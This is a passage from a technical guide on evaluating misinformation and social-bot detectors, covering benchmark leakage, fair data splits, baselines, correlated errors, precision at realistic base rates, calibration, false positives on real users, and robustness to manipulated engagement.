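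Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, measured the effect by keeping all posts about an event on the same side of the split. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, trained on earlier posts and tested on later ones. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, extended this split by date to models that also use comments and profiles, including Bi-GCN, a graph neural network that passes information up and down the reply tree.

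| Model and measure | Dataset | Random split | Fairer split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, accuracy, split by event | Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| | Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| | PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |
| BERT, macro-F1, split by date | Twitter15 | 87.9% | 52.9% |
| | Twitter16 | 91.5% | 47.2% |
| | PHEME | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| | Weibo | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| Bi-GCN, accuracy, split by date | Twitter15 | 83.8% | 41.5% |

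The event test and the Bi-GCN test have four classes, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time, while the BERT test has two classes. SMAN scored 30.5% on unseen events, though its developers reported 92.9% on Twitter15. A simple network that averaged the words of the post and its comments scored 48.7%, higher than all eight established models.

Mu and colleagues report that Bi-GCN's accuracy on Twitter15 fell by at least 39.4% in relative terms, though their printed accuracies imply a slightly larger drop. Training on old posts and testing on new ones cut accuracy by half, and the reverse cut it by 41%, to 49.8%. The model uses data on who replied to whom, but this did not prevent the loss of accuracy on new topics.

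Copied text explains part of the fall. With a random split, 35 of the 149 Twitter15 test posts were nearly identical to a training post, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. With a split by date, only three of the 148 test posts were nearly identical to a training post.

A model can also use dates as a shortcut to predict the label. In Twitter16 and the Weibo dataset, rumours and non-rumours come from periods that don't overlap, so Mu and colleagues had to divide each class by date separately. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) found that a random forest could score an F1 above 80% on Twitter15 and Twitter16 using only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which indicate when it was posted.

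Separating events doesn't remove every shortcut either. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine several older collections to balance the classes, and posts from different collections spread differently. Wu and Hooi gave a random forest only the number of reactions to each post and the period they covered. On unseen events, its accuracy was 44% on Twitter15 and 56% on Twitter16, higher than all eight established models on both. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, the same method was 27% accurate, close to guessing.

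### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *RumorGuard* (November 2026) includes results on Twitter15 and Twitter16, and gives Bi-GCN an accuracy of 83.7% on Twitter15. Bi-GCN scored almost exactly the same with a random split in the table above, which suggests that the newer comparison also mixes events. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) is more careful and tests its model on unseen events, another platform, another dataset and later posts.

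A split by date is not always a hard test. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined the ISOT corpus, which takes its true articles from Reuters and its fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only the "subject" field had a perfect F1, because true and fake articles never share a subject. In a naive random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the subject field, the duplicates and the word "Reuters" lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981, since the classifier could still detect Reuters' house style.

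House style changes little from one year to the next, so splitting this cleaned corpus by date barely affected the scores. When the best simple model was tested on subjects absent from its training data, its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, largely because the share of fake articles in the test set had dropped from 46% to 12%. When Verma restored the original share, F1 was 0.94. DistilBERT, a larger language model, scored higher than the simple model on the random split (0.999) but only 0.69 on the new subjects, even with the share restored. On LIAR's short political statements, all the models ranked false statements above true ones only slightly more often than chance.

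The standard graph benchmarks have problems too. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, tested five graph neural networks on the PolitiFact and GossipCop data, which UPFD and many later systems also used. On GossipCop, a plain network that ignored all links was 90.8% accurate. Four of the graph models scored between 91.2% and 91.7%, and the fifth scored 96.1%. Rewiring the links at random left accuracy above 90%. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions of the nodes, two graph models still scored about 80%, probably because the size of a story's graph is related to its label. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned anything from who shared a story with whom.

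Effects this large are unusual in machine learning. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured leakage across 2,047 datasets. In its tests on 129 datasets with dates, ignoring time inflated AUC by an average of only 0.023 where the data changed over time, and by almost nothing elsewhere. The effect is probably larger in news datasets because one event produces many near-copies with the same label.

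### Leaks that come from joining the data

A joint dataset has the shortcuts of both fields' datasets, and they can reinforce each other. TwiBot-20 labels verified accounts as human, and MisBot takes half of its true posts from eight verified news accounts. A model trained on both could use "verified" as a shortcut for each task, and its builder might then mistakenly conclude that sharing layers between the tasks had helped.

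Joining also creates new routes for leakage, starting with accounts that appear on both sides of the split. Suppose 70% of posts go into the training set at random, and an account with five posts has one of them in the test set. The chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is

$$1-0.3^4\approx 0.99$$

Even for an account with two posts, the chance is 70%. If most of an account's posts have the same label, the classifier can recognise the account and predict that label.

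This may have affected Wu and Hooi's remedy for the event problem, a system that describes each publisher by combining their posts. It beat the best earlier model on unseen events by 19 points on Twitter15 and 21 on Twitter16. But their split separated events but not publishers, and for most publishers in Twitter15, all posts had the same label. Part of the gain may therefore come from recognising publishers, which would be useful on a platform where the publishers are already known but wouldn't help with new accounts.

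A random split also biases the comparison between joint and separate systems. Suppose that no system can classify more than 60% of genuinely new posts correctly, and that account information is worthless for them. In a random test set, a text classifier recognises the events behind 30% of the posts and gets all of those right. A joint system recognises the same events, plus the accounts behind half of the remaining posts:

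- Text classifier: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%
- Joint system: 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 86%

The joint system appears to be 14 points better, although it has no advantage on new posts.

Graph links can carry information across the split even when no account or event appears on both sides. In a graph neural network, a link between a test account and a training account mixes their descriptions. If a builder divides accounts at random into 70%, 10% and 20%, the share of links that cross from one set to another is

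$$1-(0.7^2+0.1^2+0.2^2)=46\%$$

Some of these links are legitimate evidence, because new accounts do follow old ones. But a link that formed after the system would have had to decide leaks future information into the test.

The same applies to account features collected long after the post, as some of the tweets in UPFD's sharing histories probably were. If a hoax gets its author suspended, a profile that is missing two years later may reveal that the post was false. Hays and colleagues left out two old bot datasets that were available only as lists of account IDs, because too much time had passed to download the profiles again.

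Comments can also leak the answer. In Mu and colleagues' date tests on two Weibo datasets, a model that used only the comments was up to 93.8% and 94.4% accurate. Comments on false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "truth". A model can fairly use readers' early doubts as evidence, but not comments that quote the published fact-check.

Account labels calculated from post labels can leak test labels in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a politician has made five statements, each with a truth rating from 1 to 6, and the dataset labels the politician with their average, 2.6. Four of the statements are in the training set, and their ratings add up to 8. The fifth is in the test set, and its rating must be 5 × 2.6 − 8 = 5. Rounding the average to 3 would still leave only 5 or 6 as possible ratings, which both mean mostly true or better. *Network-based Fake News Detection* (2019)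 avoids this leak by calculating each user's susceptibility to fake news from the training labels alone and giving users with no history in the training set a neutral value.

Finally, a language model may have been trained on the fact-checks before anyone split the dataset. Thibault and colleagues warn that this may be true of their own GPT-4 results. All the benchmarks in this section are older than today's language models, so only newly collected posts can rule out this overlap.

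### Four cuts, and what they cost

The cut by date comes first because it determines which events and accounts appear in the training data. Links are cut last because removing posts and accounts already removes many links.

1. **Cut by date.** Put the earliest 70% of posts in the training set, the next 10% in the validation set and the latest 20% in the test set. Apply the boundary to everything else as well: a story that started spreading before it contributes only its earlier reposts to training, and fact-checks published after it don't count as training labels. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) reports that most research on predicting reposts assigns whole cascades at random instead, which lets future information into training.
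2. **Cut by event.** Remove test posts about any event that appears in the earlier sets. If the dataset has no event labels, group posts whose text differs by only a few characters, then group the rest by topic and check the larger groups by hand.
3. **Cut by account.** Remove test posts whose publisher appears in the earlier sets. Keep them as a second test set, because a real platform will also have to judge posts from accounts it knows.
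4. **Cut the crossing links.** Delete every link between the test set and the earlier sets. For the second test set, keep the links that already existed when the post appeared.

The first split discards few posts but changes the mix of classes. After a split by date, rumours make up 55% of the training posts in Twitter15 and 35% of the test posts. Scores from the two kinds of split therefore aren't directly comparable unless whoever builds the split restores the balance of classes. Twitter16 can't be split by date in the ordinary way.

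Once the data are split by date, separating them by event as well removes few test posts. In the date splits of Mu and colleagues, between 2% and 7% of test posts closely resembled a training post. The share removed would be somewhat higher, since people can describe one event in different words. The problem is more serious when a dataset covers few events. PHEME covers only nine, so its thousands of posts amount to nine separate tests of whether a model can handle a new event. When Mu and colleagues held out one event at a time, BERT's F1 averaged 70.7%, with a spread of about five points.

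Cutting by account usually discards the most test posts. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts and the date cut leaves 2,000 for testing. If the event cut removes 5% of those and publishers seen earlier wrote 40% of the rest, only 1,140 posts remain. Removing every story with a returning sharer would shrink the test set far more. If each sharer has a 30% chance of having appeared earlier, the chance that a story with 20 sharers has only new ones is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. It is better to keep the story and delete the returning sharers from its graph.

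*SMSD* (2026), which describes a system for finding accounts that spread misinformation, shows that much of this is practical. Its developers order users by their first interaction, train on the first 70%, and test on the last 15%. They also rebuild each user's features from the data available at the time.

Cutting links loses no posts, but it makes new accounts look more isolated than they are. Dividing the graph along existing community boundaries should leave fewer links to cut. According to *BSG4Bot* (2024), TwiBot-22 comes with ten separate communities of 10,000 accounts each, which could be used for this. Half the accounts in each community are bots, compared with 14% in the full dataset, so the builder would again have to correct for the difference.

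The validation set needs to be split the same way as the test set. Verma saved DistilBERT after each pass through the training data and kept the version that did best on articles with the same subjects as the training set. Its F1 on those articles was 0.9995, which did not reveal the collapse on new subjects.

### A shallow tree as a check

After making the cuts, the builder can use the method of Hays and colleagues to look for shortcuts that remain. The check takes a few minutes:

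1. Give a decision tree the simplest facts about each record: posting date, common words, number of reactions, account age, verified status and the collection it came from.
2. Train trees with one to four levels, separately for posts and for accounts.
3. Test them on both the random split and the new one.
4. Compare their scores with the full model's and with the score for always choosing the larger class. If a tree comes close to the full model, read its questions.

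| Random split | New split | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree does well | Tree does badly | The cuts removed an overlap | "Does the post mention Paul Walker?" |
| Tree does well | Tree does well | The shortcut is in how someone collected the data | "Has the account tweeted 'earthquake'?" |
| Tree does badly | Tree does badly | No simple shortcut among these facts | |

In the second case, splitting the same dataset further will not help. The builder has to remove the feature, collect better examples, or hold out an entire source, as in the leave-one-dataset-out test. But a simple question can also be a good one. If all the accounts created within one hour belong to a botnet, the creation time is real evidence, and only someone who knows how the data was put together can tell it from an artifact.

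A dataset isn't necessarily clean just because a tree fails on it. The Reuters style in ISOT was spread over so many words that deleting the 1,000 most useful ones still left an F1 of 0.93. Verma also suggests training on a very small sample. In ISOT, 543 articles were enough for an F1 of 0.93, which is suspiciously few for a task that should require checking facts. The equivalent test for graph models is the random rewiring that Karn and Jensen used. If a joint system scores just as well with the links between accounts and posts scrambled, its advantage over two separate classifiers doesn't come from those links.

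## Scoring a joint system against two separate ones

A joint system that outscores a content classifier and an account classifier on clean test data may still not be worth building. The gain may come from extra training data or more careful tuning, and a simple rule that combines the two classifiers' scores may do just as well.

### The systems to compare

A fair comparison includes four kinds of system, all with the same data, split and tuning effort.

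| System | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A simple classifier for each task, such as logistic regression | Does the task need a complicated model? |
| The best available classifier for each task | What would the platform get without joining anything? |
| A rule that combines the two best classifiers' scores | How much comes from merely exchanging scores? |
| The joint model | How much do shared layers or a graph add to that? |

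The combining rule can be a logistic regression with two inputs. If $p$ is the content classifier's probability that a post is false and $q$ is the account classifier's probability that its author is fake, the combined probability $P$ that the post is false comes from

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a+b\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+c\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The builder fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ on the validation set. If $c$ is close to zero, the account score adds almost nothing, and on data like MisBot $c$ might even be negative. This rule is already a joint system, but it takes very little computation.

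Simple methods can score almost as well as complex ones. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, detected bots on TwiBot-22 by combining separate scores for an account's links, profile, text and behaviour. A plain average of the four calibrated scores had an F1 of 0.592, compared with 0.596 for the full system, which used tuned weights and an extra component for cases where the scores disagree. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.567 without using a graph, one point below the best earlier graph model. Such results support the advice of Hays and colleagues to train simple models alongside complex ones.

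Equal tuning matters because researchers tend to spend more time on their own system. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues tested special training methods for multi-task models on language and vision tasks. None did better than ordinary training on a weighted sum of the losses. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey of image models, uses the same kind of systematic search to find good settings for every model, including the single-task ones. If a joint model gets 50 tuning attempts, each separate classifier should get 50 too.

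Using the same data also means using the same test cases. *MisinfoTeleGraph* (2025) reports that a graph model clearly beat a text model on German Telegram messages, with an F1 for misinformation of 0.989 against 0.917. But the printed precision and recall imply that about 22% of the graph model's test messages were factual, compared with 24% of the text model's. The smallest test sets that fit these figures have 59 and 74 messages, respectively. The graph model may well be better, but the two models don't seem to have been tested on the same messages.

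When two systems classify the same posts, only the posts that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is more accurate. Suppose the joint model gets 60 posts right that the combining rule gets wrong, and the combining rule gets 40 right that the joint model gets wrong. If the two were equally accurate, chance would typically produce a lead of about 10 for one or the other, so the joint model's lead of 20 is borderline evidence that it is better. The evidence is weaker still if most of the 60 posts are about one event.

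### The 2026 benchmark of graph and non-graph methods

*Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a comparison with simple baselines. It tested graph neural networks against logistic regression, a support vector machine and a plain neural network on seven datasets in English, Indonesian and Polish. Every model received the same TF-IDF weights for up to 5,000 words and the same data split. The graph models also received links from each text to the two or five texts most similar to it, so any advantage should come from those links.

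The table gives F1 in percent. The last column is a recalculation explained below.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Plain neural network | Best graph model | Plain network, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLICK-ID (Indonesian clickbait) | 50.3 | 57.0 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| COVID-19 | 71.9 | 74.9 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| FakeNewsNet | 60.0 | 66.4 | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| ISOT | 67.9 | 73.2 | 96.8 | 87.2 |
| LIAR | 49.4 | 48.1 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
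| MIPD (Polish) | 63.6 | 68.5 | 88.6 | 81.6 |
| WELFake | 63.4 | 66.8 | 91.9 | 79.5 |

The graph models beat the plain network by 11 to 25 points, but Kuntur and colleagues chose the best graph configuration for each dataset, while the baselines had fixed settings. The graphs also link similar texts rather than people, so the benchmark doesn't test whether account information helps.

The baseline scores look odd too. Their standard deviations range from 17 to 33 points, compared with at most 6 for the graph models in the table. The standard deviation is usually about 44% of the mean, whatever the dataset, which would happen if about one run in six were averaged in as zero. Missing results seem a likelier cause than failed training, because AUC follows the same pattern and a model that has learned nothing should still have an AUC of about 0.5.

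The last column estimates the average without such zeros as $m+s^2/m$, where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. The graph models would still win on every dataset, but by less than two points on three of them. Verma's audit also found that text classifiers score about 0.98 on a cleaned version of ISOT, far above the 67.9% for logistic regression here. This benchmark's design is worth copying, but anyone who copies it should check each baseline against scores reported by other researchers.

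### Shuffling one task's signal

An ablation removes or damages part of a system to show how much that part contributes. For a pipeline, the builder can shuffle the scores among the accounts, which keeps their range the same, and retrain the content classifier. If F1 drops from 0.80 to 0.79, correct account scores added about one point.

Retraining is important because a classifier that learned from real scores will make extra mistakes when given shuffled ones, even if the text could have supplied the same information.

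To test whether account labels help a two-output model judge posts, the builder can shuffle the account labels used in training but not the post labels. If the model still judges posts better than a separate classifier does, the gain came from something other than the account labels, such as a larger network. Shuffling only the post labels tests whether they help the model judge accounts. A stricter version of the first test shuffles labels only among accounts of similar age and audience size, in case the labels mostly reflect popularity.

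It also helps to check that the ablation can detect a useful signal. Karn and Jensen did this for their tests on GossipCop and PolitiFact by creating artificial graphs in which only the links carried information. Graph models clearly beat a plain network on these graphs, where the plain network could only guess. This shows that graph models can learn from links, so the small effect of rewiring the real graphs is probably due to the benchmarks rather than the models.

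### When both classifiers make the same mistakes

The most obvious way to combine two classifiers is to flag a case only when both flag it. For example, in a set of 100,000 pairs of a post and the account that shared it, each classifier might catch 90% of its targets and wrongly flag 5% of everything else.

| Post and account | Pairs | Flagged by both, independent errors | Flagged by both, shared errors |
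|---|---|---|---|
| False, fake | 1,000 | 810 | 810 |
| False, authentic | 1,000 | 45 | 45 |
| True, fake | 4,000 | 180 | 180 |
| True, authentic | 94,000 | 235 | 4,700 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,270 | 5,735 |
| Share of flags that are false and fake | | 64% | 14% |

In the third column, the classifiers make their mistakes independently, so both wrongly flag only 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the true posts from authentic accounts. In the last column, they wrongly flag exactly the same true posts from authentic accounts, so requiring both to agree rules out none of these errors. The content classifier alone would flag 6,700 pairs, and 13% of those would be false posts from fake accounts. Shared errors therefore remove nearly all the gain from adding the account classifier.

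Real systems fall somewhere between the two columns. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the formula for two medical tests. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the rates at which the tests wrongly flag healthy people, then

$$P(\text{both wrongly flag})=f_1f_2+\mathrm{cov}$$

where cov is the covariance of the two tests among healthy people. It is zero if their errors are independent. Here it can be at most 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475, and dividing it by that maximum gives the correlation of the errors.

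| Correlation of errors on true, authentic pairs | Flags | Share that are false and fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,270 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 1,717 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 2,610 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3,503 | 23% |
| 1 | 5,735 | 14% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the number of innocent pairs flagged, from 235 to 682.

Classifiers that share features are likely to make correlated errors. If both read the text of the post, a real person who writes clumsily in a second language may look both unreliable and automated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or a base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Two good classifiers built on the same language model may therefore do little to catch each other's mistakes.

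*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.54 to 0.97 between models that predicted how much work a software project would take. In the one dataset with human estimates, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.92 with each other but only 0.31 to 0.34 with the human's. If content moderation is similar, a human reviewer would be a better second opinion than another model trained on the same features.

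Requiring agreement also misses many false posts. With independent errors, the rule flags only 855 of the 2,000 false posts (43%), mostly because half come from authentic accounts. Flagging a post when either classifier gives a positive result would catch 95% of the false posts, but only 13% of the 14,680 flagged posts would be false. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in medicine: requiring both tests to be positive usually makes a positive result more reliable, while accepting either makes a negative result more reliable.

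### Two F1 scores and four kinds of case

Researchers often sum up a multi-task model in one number, such as the average of its F1 scores on the two tasks, but an average can hide a loss on one task. Suppose separate classifiers have an F1 of 0.60 on posts and 0.80 on accounts, and a joint model has 0.54 and 0.90. The average rises from 0.70 to 0.72, although the joint model is worse at judging posts. The image survey uses the average percentage change, which is also positive here: (−10% + 12.5%)/2 = +1.25%. Averages are even less useful when the F1 scores are defined differently, as they seem to be in DualDet's table.

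Separate F1 scores can also conceal an important change. These two systems judge posts from the same 100,000 pairs:

| Post and account | Pairs | Flagged by separate content classifier | Flagged by joint system |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, fake | 1,000 | 900 | 990 |
| False, authentic | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |
| True, fake | 4,000 | 200 | 1,600 |
| True, authentic | 94,000 | 4,700 | 3,300 |

Both systems flag 1,800 false posts and 4,900 true ones, so their precision, recall and F1 are identical. But the joint system relies much more on who posted. It flags 40% of the true posts from fake accounts, compared with 5% for the other system, and misses nearly twice as many of the false posts from authentic accounts. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does, and to whom. The joint system might suit a platform that doesn't mind hiding true posts from fake accounts, but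 it would be worse for a dissident posting under a false name.

An evaluation should report results for all four kinds of case, and a platform should decide what each error costs before it sees them.

### Precision at the real base rate

Benchmarks usually contain far more false posts and fake accounts than a platform does. If a share $\pi$ of posts is false and a classifier flags a share $r$ of the false posts and $f$ of the true ones, its precision is

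$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

With $r=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, precision is 95% in a test set where half the posts are false. It falls to 27% when 2% are false, as in the example above, and to 3.5% when 0.2% are false. AUC is the same in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

A low base rate can reverse the ranking of two systems. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which tests detectors for AI-generated images, calculates precision for a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. A combination of detectors would have a precision of 0.13, compared with 0.57 for a single detector, because the combination wrongly flagged real images 9.4 times as often.

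The true base rate is rarely known, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates and stating the rates assumed. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, includes test sets at five base rates from 0.05% to 5%. A joint benchmark would need a range for each of the four kinds of case, since false posts and fake accounts can become more common independently of each other.

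### Calibration

A score is well calibrated if, among posts given a 20% chance of being false, about 20% are false. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bands and averages the size of the gap between each band's average prediction and its actual share of positives, weighted by the number of cases in the band.

Qian and colleagues calibrated each score with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve on validation data to convert raw scores into probabilities. This lowered the ECE of the plain average from 0.26 to 0.09. AUC stayed at 0.781 and F1 rose only from 0.589 to 0.592, so neither measure would have shown the poor calibration. The cut-off with the best F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.18. A platform that removed every account with a raw score above 0.9, treating that score as 90% certainty, would have misjudged how certain it was.

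Calibration also depends on the base rate. On a test set where half the posts are false, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds that a post is false are 9 to 1. On a platform where 2% of posts are false, the same score gives odds of 9 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.18, a probability of 16%.

### Recall by hour and by campaign

A system that finds a hoax after two days can have the same recall as one that finds it in ten minutes. Researchers can show the difference by testing systems at several deadlines, using only the data available by each one. *RumorGuard* includes such a test, in which every model was relatively inaccurate with only the source post and accuracy improved as comments arrived. On Twitter16, a few older models became slightly worse after 12 hours, perhaps because later comments were less relevant.

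Since account evidence should help most in the first minutes, a joint system could be valuable even if it only matches a content classifier after 24 hours. Each system's cut-offs should be set so that both wrongly flag the same share of true posts at every deadline. Otherwise a system can get high early recall by flagging more posts.

Recall should also be counted separately for campaigns, because one large campaign can dominate the total. In the Doppelgänger wave, a system that caught all 150,000 or more quote-posts but none of the roughly 50 personas would have found over 99.9% of the posts, yet missed the ones the operation was meant to spread.

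The evaluator must first define when a system has found a campaign, for example when it groups at least ten of the campaign's accounts before half of the posts have appeared. The evaluator should then report how many campaigns the system found and how many innocent groups investigators had to examine for each campaign found. This measure will be imprecise because few datasets contain more than a handful of campaigns.

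### Real users labelled as bots

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify, including those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and bots that were mostly self-declared. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019, then resampled the data so that 15% of accounts were bots.

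With a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to humans and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When the humans were German politicians, 76% of the flags were wrong. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser manually checked the 27 politicians who scored above the cut-off and found possible automation in only one, who automatically forwarded her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that a later version of Botometer performed better overall.

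The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots and 7% of the German politicians crossed the cut-off at least once. A joint system could therefore classify the same post differently because its author's score had changed, so an evaluation should score the accounts on several days.

In a joint system, such errors can also suppress true posts, even though their authors can't control who shares them. To measure this, the evaluator can keep true posts unchanged, replace their authentic sharers with suspected bots and count how often the verdict changes. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) uses a similar test for gender bias in language models that judge news, changing only how a statement presents its speaker.

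### Unequal errors across languages and groups

Botometer had an AUC of 0.93 when distinguishing bots from US politicians, but 0.77 when distinguishing nearly the same bots from German politicians. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, many detectors for other languages still rely on classifiers trained on English. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) warns that false positives can fall disproportionately on non-English speakers and users of minority dialects. If a content classifier has the same weakness, its errors will coincide with the account detector's for these users, and requiring the two to agree won't protect them.

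Small test sets can make such gaps impossible to confirm. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited a moderation system on 790 items. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 in English, a gap of 8 percentage points. The estimated chance of detecting such a gap with a test of this size was only 11%. An evaluator needs about 430 true posts by authentic users in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one. A random sample will seldom contain that many from a small language community, so the evaluator has to collect extra posts from that community.

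### When a person should decide

A person should decide whether a platform removes an account that may belong to a real user or hides a post because of its content. Human review is also necessary when the two classifiers disagree, because a combined score near the middle can mean either weak evidence or strong evidence in opposite directions. Software can rank cases and take brief, reversible steps, such as delaying a burst of posts from accounts that all signed up in the same minute.

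Review only helps if the reviewers are good at it. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), native English speakers spotted bots with an F1 of 0.516, and non-native speakers with only 0.153. Reviewers should know the language of the accounts they judge and see account records that ordinary users can't. They should also form a first opinion before seeing the classifier's score, or they may repeat its mistakes.

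The number of flags determines how carefully reviewers can check each one. At five minutes per case, the 1,270 flags in the worked example take 106 hours to review. With shared errors, there are 5,735 flags, which take 478 hours.

### Test data from appeals

When a reviewer upholds a user's appeal, the platform identifies a false positive in its own recent traffic, which no public benchmark can provide. If the platform records which classifier was wrong, the language and the reason for the reversal, it can see whether the two classifiers tend to fail together.

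Appeals are a biased sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 accounts, 100 users appeal and 40 succeed. The 40% success rate may overstate the error rate, because wronged users may be more likely to appeal. The platform knows only that at least 40 of the removals were wrong. Many real users never appeal, perhaps because they don't understand the notice or have given up on the platform. To estimate the error rate, reviewers also need to examine a random sample of removals that nobody challenged.

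Appeals against removals provide no information about the fake accounts and false posts that the system missed. Fanshawe and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem in medicine, where estimates are generally biased if they ignore the fact that only patients with a positive first test receive the second. The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged cases as well. In the worked example, the 98,730 unflagged pairs contain 1,145 false posts, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 12. That is enough to show that the system misses many false posts, but comparing two systems reliably would require a much larger sample.

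## Testing against operators who adapt

A test set shows how operators behaved when the data was collected. Splitting the data by date allows testing on newer posts, but the operators who wrote them were responding to older detectors, if any. Once a platform uses a new system to remove accounts, operators can notice which ones survive and change their behaviour, so the system may perform worse than it did on any fixed test set.

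### What a joint system gains and risks

Suppose 2% of posts are false, and one false post has three signs of being false. Its wording is 4 times as common among false posts as among true ones, its mix of sharers is 5 times as common, and its timing is 6 times as common. If these signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 120.

| Signals the operator disguises | Remaining likelihood ratio | Probability that the post is false |
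|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 71% |
| Wording | 30 | 38% |
| Wording and sharers | 6 | 11% |
| All three | 1 | 2% |

A content classifier would return to 2% as soon as the operator fixed the wording. The joint system would still have enough evidence to send the post to a fact-checker, and the operator would have to disguise all the evidence at once to avoid the referral.

One manipulated signal can corrupt the judgements of both the post and the account. Suppose someone buys bot engagement for a journalist's true post, and the system treats suspicious engagement as evidence against both the post and its author, with a likelihood ratio of 6 in each case. The probability that the post is false rises from 2% to 11%, and the probability that the account is fake rises from 5% to 24%. If each verdict then counts as evidence for the other, both probabilities rise again without any new evidence. Two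 separate classifiers that ignored engagement would not have been affected by the purchase.

### Graph detectors under manipulated engagement

Researchers have simulated operators who manipulate a detector's inputs. Malcom, an early framework, generated fake comments. MARL, a later one, controlled bots, cyborgs and crowd workers that engaged with chosen stories. In *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, Zeng, Peng and Li (2025) reran MARL and built a stronger simulation that also uses information about how users and stories cluster in the network.

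They trained five graph neural networks on the PolitiFact and GossipCop data, then added engagement from 170 simulated malicious accounts on PolitiFact and 1,600 on GossipCop. They did not change the text of the stories. The table gives the share of GossipCop stories that each detector misclassified afterwards.

| Detector | Fake stories, random changes | Fake stories, MARL | Fake stories, new simulation | True stories, new simulation |
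|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 18% | 80% | 90% | 32% |
| GCN | 25% | 78% | 87% | 52% |
| GraphSAGE | 15% | 13% | 21% | 42% |
| Bi-GCN | 17% | 28% | 60% | 47% |
| GCAN | 33% | 78% | 88% | 46% |

On PolitiFact, the new simulation's success rate ranged from 19% to 69%, depending on the detector and on whether the stories were true or fake.

The last column is as worrying as the others, because someone who wanted to discredit accurate reporting could get a third to a half of these true stories flagged without changing their text. None of the five detectors judges accounts, so the study doesn't measure how much the same engagement would have distorted a verdict on accounts.

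These figures are probably close to a worst case. The simulated operators controlled accounts that were already part of the network and learned from the detector's verdicts, whereas real operators see only the actions the platform takes. Still, random changes left 15% to 33% of the fake GossipCop stories misclassified, though the detectors would have misclassified some of those without any changes.

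GraphSAGE resisted best on GossipCop's fake stories, perhaps because it keeps a story's own description separate from the average of its neighbours. But it had no such advantage on PolitiFact, so the choice of network doesn't solve the problem.

Stories with little engagement were the easiest to manipulate. On PolitiFact, manipulation in the new simulation made GraphSAGE misclassify 44% of fake stories with fewer than ten engagements, compared with 35% of those with at least 100. This is a problem for joint systems because account evidence should be most useful in the first minutes, when few accounts have shared a story.

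Zeng and colleagues also retrained the detectors on the manipulated network. Without retraining, their simulation had lowered the average probability that detectors assigned to fake stories by 72%. With retraining, the average on GossipCop fell by about a third, from 89% to 58%. The retraining data included the manipulated links around the target stories, so retraining may help less with new stories.

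### The signals that degraded least

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* compares text with account history on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One classifier used 12 simple features of the profile description and a single tweet. Another used 24 features of the account's record, such as account age, follower count and username structure.

| Test | Text features, AUC | Account history, AUC |
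|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.830 | 0.977 |
| Held-out accounts, original tweets | 0.842 | – |
| Bots' tweets altered to resemble human ones | 0.785 | Essentially unchanged |
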